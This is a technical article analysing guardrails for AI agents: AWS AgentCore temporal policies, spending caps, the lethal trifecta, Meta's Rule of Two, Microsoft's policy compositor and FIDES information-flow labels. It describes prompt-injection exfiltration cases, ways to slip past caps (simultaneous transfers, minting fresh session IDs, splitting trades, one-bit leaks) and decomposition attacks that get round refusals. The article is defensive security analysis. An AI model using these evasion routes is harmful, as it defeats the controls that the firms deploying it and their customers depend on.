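Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS platform on which companies build and run AI agents. A component called the Gateway checks each tool call against the customer's rules before the tool runs. AWS announced a preview of these rules in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*) and their general availability in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). The first rules, written in Cedar, applied to each request separately, so they couldn't track a total across requests, as a bank does when it adds up a customer's cash deposits for the day. In August 2026, AWS added temporal policies, which also take into account what the agent did earlier in the same session.

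### Why the first rules had no memory

AWS left memory out of Cedar to keep decisions fast and repeatable. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids requests, and the Gateway allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. An auditor who wants to know why the Gateway blocked a refund can submit the same request again and get the same decision.

The lack of memory helps most with automated analysis. AWS's software turns a set of rules into a logical formula and searches for requests on which the rules go wrong. Because the decision depends only on the request, a proof about all possible requests covers everything the gate can ever do. AWS gives these examples of mistakes that the software catches:

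- One rule permits refunds to customers whose tier is both gold and platinum. No customer has two tiers, so the rule never permits anything. Its author meant "or".
- Another permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 100 units or fewer than 100 units, which covers every order.
- A third permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while a forbid rule blocks refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. The forbid rule wins, so the permit rule has no effect.

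AgentCore runs such checks when an administrator attaches rules to a gateway, and rejects the rules if it finds an error. It also omits from the agent's tool list any tools that the rules would always block, so an agent following planted instructions may never learn that those tools exist.

None of this limits an agent's total spending. If orders below $1,000 need no approval, an agent can place sixty orders for $950 each and spend $57,000 without approval. AWS's launch post for temporal policies, *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, says the new rules address problems such as a series of orders that each stay below the approval threshold.

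### Rules that refer to earlier events

AWS writes temporal policies in Dogwood, an open-source language built on Cedar. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, so customers can keep their existing rules. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's interpreter answers a question about the past, puts the answer in a field of the current request (a derived attribute), and passes the request to Cedar. Cedar still has no memory, but the derived attribute gives it a summary of the history.

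The Gateway records up to three events for each tool call. A request event holds the inputs the agent supplied. A response event follows if the tool succeeds, and it also holds the tool's output. An error event follows if a rule blocks the call or the tool fails. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes four operators for searching these events, each looking back at most 24 hours. The examples below come from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*.

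| Operator | What it finds out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly within` | Whether a matching event happened in the window | The agent may send money only to an account that it looked up in the past hour |
| `since within` | Whether a condition has held since an earlier event | The agent may make a transfer only if it has completed none since the latest approval |
| `count` | How many matching events happened | The agent may make at most three transfers in five minutes |
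| `sum` | The total of one field over the matching events | Transfers in five minutes must total less than 3,000 |

The first example compares the output of one call with the input of another. The refund to last week's sender needed a rule of this type, because the agent learned the right recipient only during the task. The rule stops the agent from using an account number that it invented or copied from a planted instruction, but it doesn't stop a thief who is also a customer of the bank, because the planted instruction can tell the agent to look up the thief's account first.

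`formerly within` can also enforce Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file. In a healthcare example from AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, an agent that has read a patient's chart can't send external notifications for the rest of the session. Reading the chart marks the whole session as sensitive, which is a simple form of taint. But the rule covers only the last 24 hours, and a session may run longer than that. AWS ends a session after 24 hours without activity but lists no other maximum lifetime, so a busy agent can apparently keep one going longer. Once 24 hours have passed since it read the chart, the agent can send notifications again. Schneider's machine would keep blocking them because it stores a single bit that never expires.

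`count` can't establish that two different people approved something, because it counts events regardless of who caused them. A gateway that authenticates its callers also keeps a separate history for each one, so a second approver's actions would not appear in the first approver's session. An approval therefore has to enter the history as the output of a tool that the agent calls. In AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, for example, a bank's agent calls `request_approval`, and a refund above $500 goes through only if that tool returned "approved" for the same charge in the past 30 minutes.

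### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's theory covers gates with any amount of memory. His security automaton has a current state and a set of permitted moves. If an action matches a permitted move, the automaton goes to the next state; otherwise it stops the run. The rule about reading files needs two states, while a spending cap needs one state for each possible total.

How much history a gate must store depends on the rule. A limit on the session total requires storing only a running total, but a limit on the total for the past 24 hours requires storing the time and amount of every trade in that period, because each trade leaves the window at a different time.

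Philip Fong (2004), in *Access Control by Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that remember which actions have happened but not their order or number. Such a monitor can enforce some well-known policies, such as a ban on reading a company's files after reading a competitor's. Fong proved that it cannot enforce everything that Schneider's automata can. Single-use approvals show the difference:

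1. After an approval and a transfer, the gate should block the next transfer.
2. After an approval, a transfer and another approval, the gate should allow the next transfer.

Both histories contain the same two kinds of action, so Fong's monitor must return the same decision for both. `since within` can distinguish them because it uses the order of events. Fong's monitor also can't keep a total, since it records two identical $15,000 trades as one.

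Schneider also proved that if a monitor can only stop a run, it can enforce a rule only when every violation becomes certain at some step. Extra memory doesn't change this. Such a monitor can't enforce a rule that the agent must eventually report each trade to the compliance department. However long the agent has delayed, it could still send the report next, so there is no step at which it has definitely broken the rule, and stopping the run would prevent it from ever sending the report.

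AgentCore's gate is milder than Schneider's monitor because it refuses one request and lets the agent continue. But it can't send the missing report, and it can't edit a request. Dogwood can therefore block a note that contains a Social Security number, but AWS tells customers that removing the number needs a different control. In the trading example, the bank could instead require the agent to report each trade before making the next. If the agent makes trades one at a time, at most one is then unreported, though it may stay unreported forever. InfoQ reports that rules about what must eventually happen are on Dogwood's roadmap. Such rules will presumably need a component that can act, or at least raise an alarm.

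### Checking the $60,000 cap

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies Dogwood to an imaginary private bank. The bank's agent looks up share prices and makes trades for wealth advisers. Among other things, the bank wants to limit the total value of trades in one session to $60,000, and the post describes how the cap should apply to three trades.

| Trade | Total including this trade | Decision |
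|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $15,000 | Allow |
| $22,000 | $37,000 | Allow |
| $30,000 | $67,000 | Block |

Any two of these trades fit within the cap, so a gate that compared each trade with only one earlier trade would allow all three. In the same way, a check on pairs of capabilities misses a danger that arises only when three are combined.

The published rule doesn't do what the table describes. In a republished copy of the post, it adds up a field named `cost` from requests to `get_market_price`, the tool that looks up a share price, and leaves out the trades themselves. If the price tool has no `cost` input, AWS's validation should reject the rule for referring to a field that doesn't exist. If the tool does have that input and the agent fills it with the price of one share, the agent could look up a $150 share, buy 1,000 shares for $150,000, and add only $150 to the total. The rule should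 add up the `cost` field of `execute_trade`, which another rule in the post already uses.

Correcting the sum still wouldn't enforce the cap, because the cap is a permit rule. The post describes the Gateway as allowing a request only if all the policies permit it, but under the documentation, one matching permit is enough when no forbid rule applies. The post contains no forbid rules, and its rule on approvals permits every trade below $25,000 without further conditions. The agent could therefore make a hundred trades of $24,000 each, or $2.4 million, whatever the cap. Policies in Progent can fail in the same way.

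A cap therefore has to be a forbid rule, accompanied by a permit rule for ordinary trades. The rule in AWS's documentation takes this form and adds up the transfer amounts. It applies as soon as the total reaches the threshold, so with a threshold of 3,000 and transfers of 1,000 each, it allows two and blocks the third. An administrator who wants to allow a total of exactly $60,000 has to write the condition as "more than" $60,000.

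Another of the post's rules is backwards. It should stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser, but as printed, it lets the agent trade only when the adviser has been out of contact that long.

The description also doesn't specify what happens after the gate blocks the $30,000 trade. If the agent then tries a $20,000 trade, that would bring completed trades to $57,000. According to the documentation, the system records a request event for "each authorized request", which suggests that the blocked trade doesn't count and the smaller one can go ahead. According to AWS's post on writing rules in natural language, however, every attempt counts, including blocked ones. Under that reading, the total is already $67,000, and one oversized request stops all trading until the earlier requests leave the window. An administrator can test this using an AgentCore mode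 that logs a rule's decisions without enforcing them.

The length of the window matters as much as the threshold. An agent that sends 1,000 twice in every five minutes never reaches the documentation's limit of 3,000, but it moves 576,000 in a day. A short window stops a sudden burst of transfers, while a long one limits the total loss, and an administrator who wants both needs two rules. Because the windows slide, an agent can't avoid a limit by splitting transfers across a boundary, as a bank customer might by depositing cash just before and just after the end of a business day. But sliding windows also can't express a budget that resets at midnight. Dogwood's roadmap also includes windows tied to the calendar.

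### Three transfers at once

Agents often make several tool calls at once, so a running total can be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. InfoQ describes AWS's example, in which an agent under a $5,000 cap sends three transfers of $2,000 before any of them finishes. The rule blocks the third transfer only if it adds up requests rather than responses.

| Transfer | Total of requests | Decision | Total of responses | Decision |
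|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $2,000 | Allow | $0 | Allow |
| Second $2,000 | $4,000 | Allow | $0 | Allow |
| Third $2,000 | $6,000 | Block | $0 | Allow |

The two rules differ by one word. With ten simultaneous transfers, the rule that adds up responses would let $20,000 through. Deciding the requests one at a time doesn't help, because a decision takes much less time than a transfer, and a response arrives only when its transfer finishes.

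A simple total of responses fails even when the agent waits for each response before sending the next request. Unlike the sum of requests, it leaves out the current request, which has no response yet. After two completed transfers the total is $4,000, which is below the $5,000 cap, so the gate allows a third and the agent spends $6,000. The rule has to add the current amount to the total before comparing it with the cap.

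Adding up requests has a drawback too. If the bank's payment system rejects a $4,000 transfer, no money moves, but the request still uses up $4,000 of the cap. Brokers face the same problem with orders that expire before anyone fills them. For a safety limit, this is the better mistake because it blocks some harmless transfers instead of letting too much money out.

Prerequisites need the opposite choice. A rule that requires an identity check before a transfer has to be based on a response showing that the check succeeded. If it were based on the request, a failed check would satisfy it.

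Single-use approvals need both, and the version in AWS's documentation has a gap because it permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the latest approval. If the agent gets one approval and sends two transfers together, neither has completed when the gate checks the other, so both go through. The private bank's rule for trades above $25,000 has the same gap, so one approval could cover two simultaneous $30,000 trades. AWS's documented cool-down rule, which blocks a transfer within a minute of the last completed one, fails in the same way. AWS advises callers to wait for each response before sending a request that depends on it. A well-behaved application can do this, but an agent under an attacker's control has no reason to wait.

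If the approval rule looked for requests instead of responses, the current transfer would block itself, because it is also a request. If each approval names a particular charge, a second rule can avoid this problem by counting the refund requests for that charge and forbidding any request that brings the count above one. The count includes the current request, so the first refund passes and the second fails, even if the two arrive almost together.

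### A new session restarts the count

Within a session, the gate no longer accepts a box of actions, because one trade can use up the limit available to the next. But the gate keeps no record from one session to the next, so if it accepts a session with $50,000 of trades, it accepts another one the same afternoon. The swap argument then applies again, with whole sessions in place of single actions.

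The customer decides what counts as a session. Its application creates a session ID and attaches it to requests, and the Gateway starts an empty history whenever it receives an ID that it hasn't seen from that caller. AWS compares four ways to assign the IDs. For the private bank, suppose that an adviser has ten conversations with the agent in a day, each with two tasks, and that the bank has corrected its $60,000 rule and given it a 24-hour window.

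| New session for each | Most the agent can trade that day | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Any number of trades below $60,000 each | The gate has no history to use |
| Task | Just under $1.2 million | The application has to decide where each task begins and ends |
| Conversation | Just under $600,000 | Every new conversation brings a new allowance |
| User | Just under $60,000 | Unrelated conversations share one history |

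AWS recommends starting with one session per conversation. A session per user is much better for a budget, but it can be too broad for other rules. If a nurse's agent reads a patient's chart in one conversation, the healthcare rule blocks notifications in all the nurse's other conversations for up to 24 hours, including those unrelated to the patient. Each request carries only one session ID, so the budget and the notification rule have to use the same scope unless the customer separates the two kinds of work.

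Even a session per user doesn't total trades across the whole firm. The Gateway combines the session ID with the caller's identity, so two advisers who send the same ID still have separate histories. Fifty advisers could together trade almost $3 million a day. A gateway that doesn't authenticate its callers merges their histories, but then one caller's trades use up another's allowance, and AWS describes temporal policies on such a gateway as advisory only.

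It also matters who controls the session ID. AWS warns in its documentation that a limit on the number of calls isn't a security control against a determined caller, who can reset the count by starting a new session. AWS is less cautious in its post on the private bank, where it claims that an agent can't bypass temporal policies whatever it does, because the policies run outside the agent's code.

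Both statements can be true, depending on how the customer connects the agent. If the agent runs on AgentCore's own hosting service, the application supplies the ID once, in a signed token that the agent can't change. The agent therefore can't reset its own count, although a user can by opening a new conversation. If the agent's program calls the Gateway directly, that program sets the ID on every request. A model that only proposes tool calls can't alter the ID, but an agent that can run code with the program's credentials could make up a new one for every trade. It couldn't avoid the count by omitting the ID, because a gateway with temporal policies rejects requests without one.

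AgentCore has a separate feature, rate limits, that does count across sessions. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes these limits, also added in August 2026, as applying to each caller, tool or model. They can limit requests, the amount of text a model processes, and new connections per second or per minute. They can't add up dollars, so a limit of ten requests a minute would allow ten trades of any size. They also let a request through if the check fails temporarily, which is reasonable for controlling computing costs but not for a spending cap.

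A bank that needs a firm limit on its own or an adviser's trades should therefore enforce it in the system that executes them. That system receives every trade, regardless of session or agent, and doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right ID. The session cap is still useful as an earlier, tighter check on a single runaway agent.

### What the memory costs

The stored history includes tool inputs and outputs, which can contain account numbers or medical details. AWS runs the store on AgentCore, but a company that uses Dogwood elsewhere has to run its own log and decide how long to keep the sensitive data in it. InfoQ reports that AWS offers the open-source interpreter for experiments, not production use.

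A longer log can slow decisions, though the 24-hour limit on windows keeps the relevant part from growing forever. AWS shows customers how long each temporal decision takes but hasn't published typical figures to compare with Cedar's.

The loss of Cedar's analysis is probably the greatest drawback, and according to InfoQ it is why AWS created a second language instead of extending Cedar. AWS's software still checks that a Dogwood rule has valid syntax and refers to tools and fields that exist, but it can't check whether the rule does what its author intended. The backwards rule about absent advisers would pass, since every name in it could be correct. Anyone can make such a mistake, and people who work on the product wrote the private bank example. Without proofs, an administrator has to read the rules carefully and test them against sequences of events, including events that happen at the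 same time.

AWS also limits each policy engine to 25 temporal policies, with at most three temporal operators per policy. The private bank's seven controls fit easily, but a long procedure might not. AWS's method for enforcing a fixed order uses one policy for each link between steps, so a chain of more than 26 steps would exceed the limit.

Agents that work in parallel may have to wait because, according to AWS, the Gateway can handle only one authorisation at a time in each session. The post therefore recommends making sessions as narrow as possible, but enforcing a budget requires broad ones. If an adviser had ten conversations in one session, all ten agents would wait in the same queue for authorisation.

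The history also doesn't carry across AWS accounts or Regions, so a temporal policy can control an agent's actions only if the gateway and all the tools behind it are in the same account and Region. If requests pass through another company's software, that software has to forward AWS's signed token, or the gateway can't connect the requests to the session.

When an administrator adds or edits a temporal policy, AWS ends all active sessions that use that policy engine, because the old history may not match the new rules. The next request in each session fails with an error, and the application has to start a new session with an empty history. If the private bank's agent has already traded $37,000 when an administrator changes the time limit on approvals, it can trade almost $60,000 more in the new session, for a total of nearly $97,000.

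The restart also affects rules about sensitive data. An agent that read a patient's chart before the restart may still have the chart's contents in its conversation, but the gate has no record that the agent read it and will let the agent send a notification. To prevent this, the application has to clear the agent's conversation whenever it starts a new session.

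## Tools that are safe alone and unsafe together

Suppose an office agent has one tool that reads the company's files and another that sends web requests. Neither tool can leak confidential files on its own, because the file reader can't send anything out of the company and the web tool can't read files. With both, the agent can read a contract and post it to any server on the internet. A rule on the arguments of the web request is little help, because the text alone doesn't show whether it came from a file.

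The agent also needs a reason to leak the contract, and a planted instruction can supply one. That takes a third capability, reading text that outsiders can write. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the combination its name. Simon Willison, who also coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all three:

- access to private data
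- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

Removing any one of these capabilities prevents the theft. As with P, Q and R earlier, limits set separately on each capability must either ban one of them outright or allow the dangerous combination.

The gate has to count capabilities rather than tools, because one tool can have several. GitHub's official server for connecting agents to its site had all three. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Even loading an image or showing the user a link can send data out. Willison lists 17 products with this kind of flaw between 2023 and 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route that let data out, but no vendor can block it for a user who combines tools from different suppliers.

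### At most two of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

The trifecta covers only theft and does not include changing state. An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta gives three ways to make an email assistant comply.

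| Property removed | Change to the assistant |
|---|---|
| A | It reads email only from trustworthy senders |
| B | It runs in a test environment without real data |
| C | It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |

An agent can also change configuration during a session. The agent in Meta's example starts on the web with A and C, then disables communication before it opens internal systems. Meta describes the attack as a path from A to B to C, but an agent can also read private data before it reads the planted instruction. To prevent theft, a gate therefore needs to track whether the session has read untrusted text and whether it has read private data, and block outgoing messages once both are true. This rule is less strict than counting the properties a session has used. An agent that sends a message and then reads a web page and a private file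 has used all three, but it can't leak the file unless it sends something else.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the Rule of Two the best practical advice available, partly because of a study in which attackers adapted their methods to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

But he objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties "safe". An agent with A and C can do harm without any private data, for example by reading strangers' posts and following any instructions in them about what to publish on the company's public account. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only on systems that aren't sensitive, such as a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

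The reply works, but the result then depends on how a developer interprets B, and the rule can't settle which interpretation is right. A developer who takes B to mean private data will approve the agent, because the public account holds no secrets. One who counts the account as a sensitive system will find that the agent has all three properties.

Agents with only B and C can fail too. The purchasing agent could order 100 monitors by mistake without reading anything an attacker wrote. Meta states that the rule doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may approve a warning without reading it. The rule also applies to only one session at a time, which leaves a gap if the agent keeps memory between sessions. The agent could save private notes to memory in a session with A and B, then read them and send them out in a later session with A and C. Both sessions appear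 to comply unless the gate counts the memory as private data.

### Combining the policies of a set of tools

The Rule of Two treats data as either private or not, and leaves developers to decide which tools have which property. Microsoft's Dynamic Security Control Compositor automates a more detailed version. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, describe how it works. (This is a different Schneider from the one who wrote *Enforceable Security Policies*.)

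Every tool has a policy with six parts. Before a session starts, the compositor combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested. The table shows two policies from the Microsoft test.

| Part of the policy | Database query | Cloud upload | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sensitivity of data | Confidential | Public | Confidential, the higher of the two |
| Data must stay inside the organisation | No | No | No, but one "yes" would decide it |
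| Direction of data flow | Internal only | Outbound | The set includes an outbound tool |
| Permitted network zones | Any | Any | The zones both permit |
| Longest session | 24 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours, the shorter of the two |
| Security controls | Access rules | Boundary and encryption rules, among others | The strictest setting of each control |

The four sensitivity levels are Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. The controls come from a US government catalogue, and a policy marks each control it includes as "allow", "restrict" or "deny".

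The compositor then refuses the session if any of these is true:

1. Two policies contradict each other, for example because one forbids external transmission and another permits operation on the public internet.
2. In the strict mode, some tool has a lower sensitivity level than the combined level.
3. The set includes an outbound tool, and either the combined level is at least Confidential or some tool's data must stay inside.
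4. No network zone is open to all the tools.
5. The set includes an outbound tool, the combined level is above Public, and a control on boundaries or data flow is at "deny".

The looser mode skips the second check. For example, the strict mode rejects a database tool at Confidential combined with a planning tool at Internal, because the planning tool lacks clearance for what the database may return, even though neither tool can send data out. The looser mode allows this pair and treats the planning tool's output as Confidential. Both modes reject the database tool combined with the cloud upload.

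Adding a tool can never loosen the combined policy, because the maximum of a list can't fall when the list gets longer, the minimum can't rise, and an intersection of zones can't grow. Any reason to refuse a set of tools also still applies when more tools are added. So removing a tool from an accepted set never makes the set unacceptable. This property let Spera describe safe combinations by listing the minimal unsafe ones.

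Adding a tool tightens the policy without reducing what the agent can do. For example, adding a file writer to a file reader relaxes no restriction, but the agent can now change files as well as read them. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a reviewer who adds a tool to an approved set needs to assess only the new tool's contribution. That is too strong, because whether the new tool is acceptable can depend on the whole set, as their own example shows.

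### Three tools that fit in pairs

Let three tools have permission to run in these network zones:

- Tool 1: A and B
- Tool 2: B and C
- Tool 3: A and C

| Tools in the session | Zones open to all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B |
| 2 and 3 | C |
| 1 and 3 | A |
| 1, 2 and 3 | None |

Every pair of tools passes, but there is nowhere all three can run together. Checking a new tool against each existing tool separately would miss this, so the compositor combines the whole set.

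The problem wouldn't arise if each tool had a range on a scale, such as permitted hours. If the tool with the latest opening time and the tool with the earliest closing time share any hours, all the other tools are permitted during those hours too. Zones have no such order, so overlap between every pair of tools doesn't guarantee that all the tools share a zone.

In the looser mode, Schneider and colleagues' fifth reason for refusal can create a conflict that a check on pairs of tools misses, although they describe zones as the only part of the policy that can do this. The fifth reason has three conditions, and a different tool can meet each one. One tool could be outbound, a second could handle Internal data, and a third could set a boundary control to "deny". If the tools are otherwise Public and set no other limits, any two of them pass, but all three together fail.

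### The test on 32 tools

Schneider and colleagues ran the compositor on a catalogue of 32 tools that share 16 policies. Ten of the tools model common company systems, and the other 22 mirror the tools of a production coding agent. The table gives the percentage of combinations that the compositor refused.

| Combination | Strict mode | Looser mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies (120) | 79.2% | 42.5% |
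| Triples of policies (560) | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools (992, counting both orders) | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Triples of tools (4,960) | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These rates measure how many combinations were refused, not how much harm was prevented. The test included no attacks or tasks. Schneider and colleagues also point out that the rates depend on how the catalogue's policies are spread across the four levels.

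The test also contained no conflict like the one between the three zones. In the looser mode, the compositor accepts any combination of 12 internal policies, and any combination of the three Public ones. That gives 66 + 3 = 69 pairs and 220 + 1 = 221 triples, exactly the numbers it accepted. Every refused triple therefore contains a refused pair, and this is true in the strict mode too. The compositor refuses a larger share of triples than of pairs because each triple contains three pairs that could conflict.

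Schneider and colleagues don't measure how much useful work would be lost, but their catalogue suggests the loss would be large. In the strict mode, an agent that runs shell commands can't also read or edit files, because the shell is Restricted and the file tools are Confidential. The looser mode allows that combination, but not with web search added. A session that requested all 22 coding tools would fail in both modes. The email tool conflicts with every other policy in the catalogue, and the fifth reason for refusal, as written, would rule out even a session with the email tool alone.

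They defend this caution on the grounds that a developer can notice a wrongly refused session and refine the policy, but nobody can recall leaked data. They also suggest dividing long workflows into shorter ones that pass the check separately, though the second workflow may then read a file that the first one wrote. The compositor can account for this if somebody specifies how sensitive the starting data is, but by default it treats that data as Public.

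### Taint during the session

A tool's policy states the most sensitive data the tool may handle, but the agent might open only public documents, or one more sensitive than the policy allows for. The compositor therefore also keeps a taint record during the session. This record holds the highest sensitivity seen so far, which can't be lowered, and a flag for data that must stay inside the organisation, which can't be cleared once set.

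In one example, an agent reads public documents and product prices, and the record stays at Public. It then queries salaries, which are Confidential and carry the flag. When it next tries to upload a file to the cloud, the compositor blocks the upload and ends the session. AWS's healthcare rule is a simpler version of this: it blocks notifications after an agent has read a patient's chart.

Under the published rules, however, this session could never have started, because it combines a database tool with an outbound one. The check before the session also rules out the example of normal work, in which an agent summarises public data and posts the summary to Slack, even though the record made during the session would have allowed this harmless task. The second phase can still catch data above a tool's declared level, but only if that data carries the flag, because the checks during the session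 test the flag rather than the sensitivity level.

Neither phase tracks whether an attacker could have written what the agent reads. The compositor keeps private data away from outbound tools even when every input is trustworthy, so it is stricter about private data than the trifecta. But it doesn't stop a planted instruction from making the agent delete internal files.

### Labels on single values

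A session-wide taint record doesn't show which parts of a call depend on untrusted input. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The emails are untrusted, so a gate that bans sending after untrusted input blocks the task. The main danger is that an email will determine the recipient, so the message can safely depend on the emails if the address doesn't.

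Information-flow control makes this distinction by putting labels on individual values. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known example for agents. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds temporal logic to it, describes its design. For the email task, it would work as follows:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program that reads the emails, summarises them and sends the result to the manager.
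2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the emails in a variable with a tag.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, writes the summary. The interpreter stores it in another tagged variable.
4. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, written as a Python function, on the tags of the recipient and the message.

A planted instruction can still spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. If the program had taken the recipient from an email, the address would carry a tag marking that source, and the policy could block it.

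*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner chooses one step at a time and can react to results. Each label in FIDES records whether data is trusted and who may read it. FIDES hides a result in a variable only if showing it would change the conversation's label. When the agent combines two values, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cai may read one document and Ben, Cai and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cai may read a report that draws on both.

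FIDES can require that trusted data determine whether a message is sent and to whom, and that every recipient is allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking enforces explicit secrecy, meaning that private data can't flow directly into a public output. The guarantee doesn't cover what the agent's choices reveal. If the agent sends a greeting only when a salary is above $100,000, the text of the greeting is harmless, but its arrival reveals that the salary is above that amount. Preventing this would mean blocking almost every public action after the agent has read anything private.

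### How many tasks the labels cost

Costa and colleagues measured the loss on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages weight the four environments equally.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| One label for the whole conversation, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
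| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

A single session-wide label halved the number of completed tasks, and labeling individual values instead recovered about a fifth of the loss. This is the closest available measure of how a session-wide label affects task completion, although it mainly concerns untrusted data, while the compositor tracks confidential data.

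FIDES completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. About 24 of those points were lost even with the checks switched off, largely because the model confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A better model should reduce that loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the single label grew from 8 points to 16. Other failures were intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a policy against untrusted instructions has to prevent.

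The policy checks stopped every attack against both agents. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, which hides untrusted text. Hiding that text therefore helps a great deal, but the policy checks provide the guarantee.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, calls its drop in completed tasks on AgentDojo comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Running time is a greater drawback. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, because it generates whole programs where other agents write a short tool call. A survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), considers such methods too slow for agents that have to respond quickly.

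In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An instruction planted in one report tells the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. With FIDES, the agent may read the file, but the conversation then counts as private, and the comment tool accepts only public data. By default, a second model with no tools processes the untrusted text. This requires an extra model call, though it can save the main model from reading long documents.

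The agent also has a tool for correcting typos in files, which can't run once untrusted text is in the conversation. Even a genuine typo report is untrusted, so once its text is in the conversation, the agent can't fix the typo unless a person approves. FIDES is less cautious when a developer forgets to label a tool, and treats that tool's output as trusted and public.

### How taint spreads

Labels of this kind accumulate. If each tool result independently has a 10% chance of being sensitive, a conversation has a 35% chance of containing no sensitive data after 10 results and a 12% chance after 20. Lists of permitted readers also shrink as the agent combines documents. If one document is open to Ana and Ben, another to Ben and Cai, and a third to Ana and Cai, the agent can send a report on any two of them to one person, but it can't send a report on all three to anyone. The three network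 zones have the same pattern.

Dividing the work among several agents helps because each has its own conversation and its own label. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without running any language models. They generated random tasks of 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many calls introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

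Labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to one another. In a star-shaped network, every message goes through a coordinator, which picks up the label and passes it on with the next piece of data it relays. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls affected was about 5 percentage points higher in the star than with direct communication. Adding agents also reduced the spread, but connecting every pair directly takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty, and somebody has to monitor each link. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped in every network. Labels kept spreading even with ideal connections, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to remove them.

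### Removing labels safely

The simplest way to remove a label is to start a new session with an empty conversation, which deletes the labeled data too. *APPA* (2026) does something similar within a larger task by giving each line of work its own label. If one line reads a suspicious email, the others aren't restricted, but they all share a record of the actions taken.

Sometimes the agent has to keep the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of exception. Declassification allows a specified release of sensitive information, and endorsement lets the agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. Both need a rule that an attacker can't trigger at will. In *SPA* (2026), the output of a quarantined model keeps the labels of all the model's inputs, so asking for a summary doesn't turn untrusted text into trusted text. SPA also labels the context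 in which a step runs, so a step inside a loop over private data counts as private. This catches some of the leaks that FIDES allows, in which choices reveal private data, but it also spreads labels to more data. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a language model can point out evidence for releasing data but can't authorise the release by itself.

FIDES can also relax a label when the output is too small to carry an instruction. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. A policy can let the planner act on that answer, because an attacker who controls the emails controls only one bit of what the planner reads. The planner passes the meeting details to the calendar in a variable it doesn't read. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their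 AgentDojo tests.

But the one-bit limit applies to each answer separately. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, and 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. A planner that follows only the user's request has little reason to ask those questions, but the labels wouldn't stop it if the policy released each answer. In FIDES, combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the gate would need a separate count of the answers to limit the total information released.

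## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

If a language model refuses a harmful task, a user can still get help by dividing it into requests that each look harmless and combining the answers elsewhere. This is task splitting, which researchers usually call a decomposition attack. Similarly, fourteen yes-or-no answers can reveal a PIN, although each one reveals almost nothing. The adversary is now the user, and the agent may never receive enough information to recognise what its work is for.

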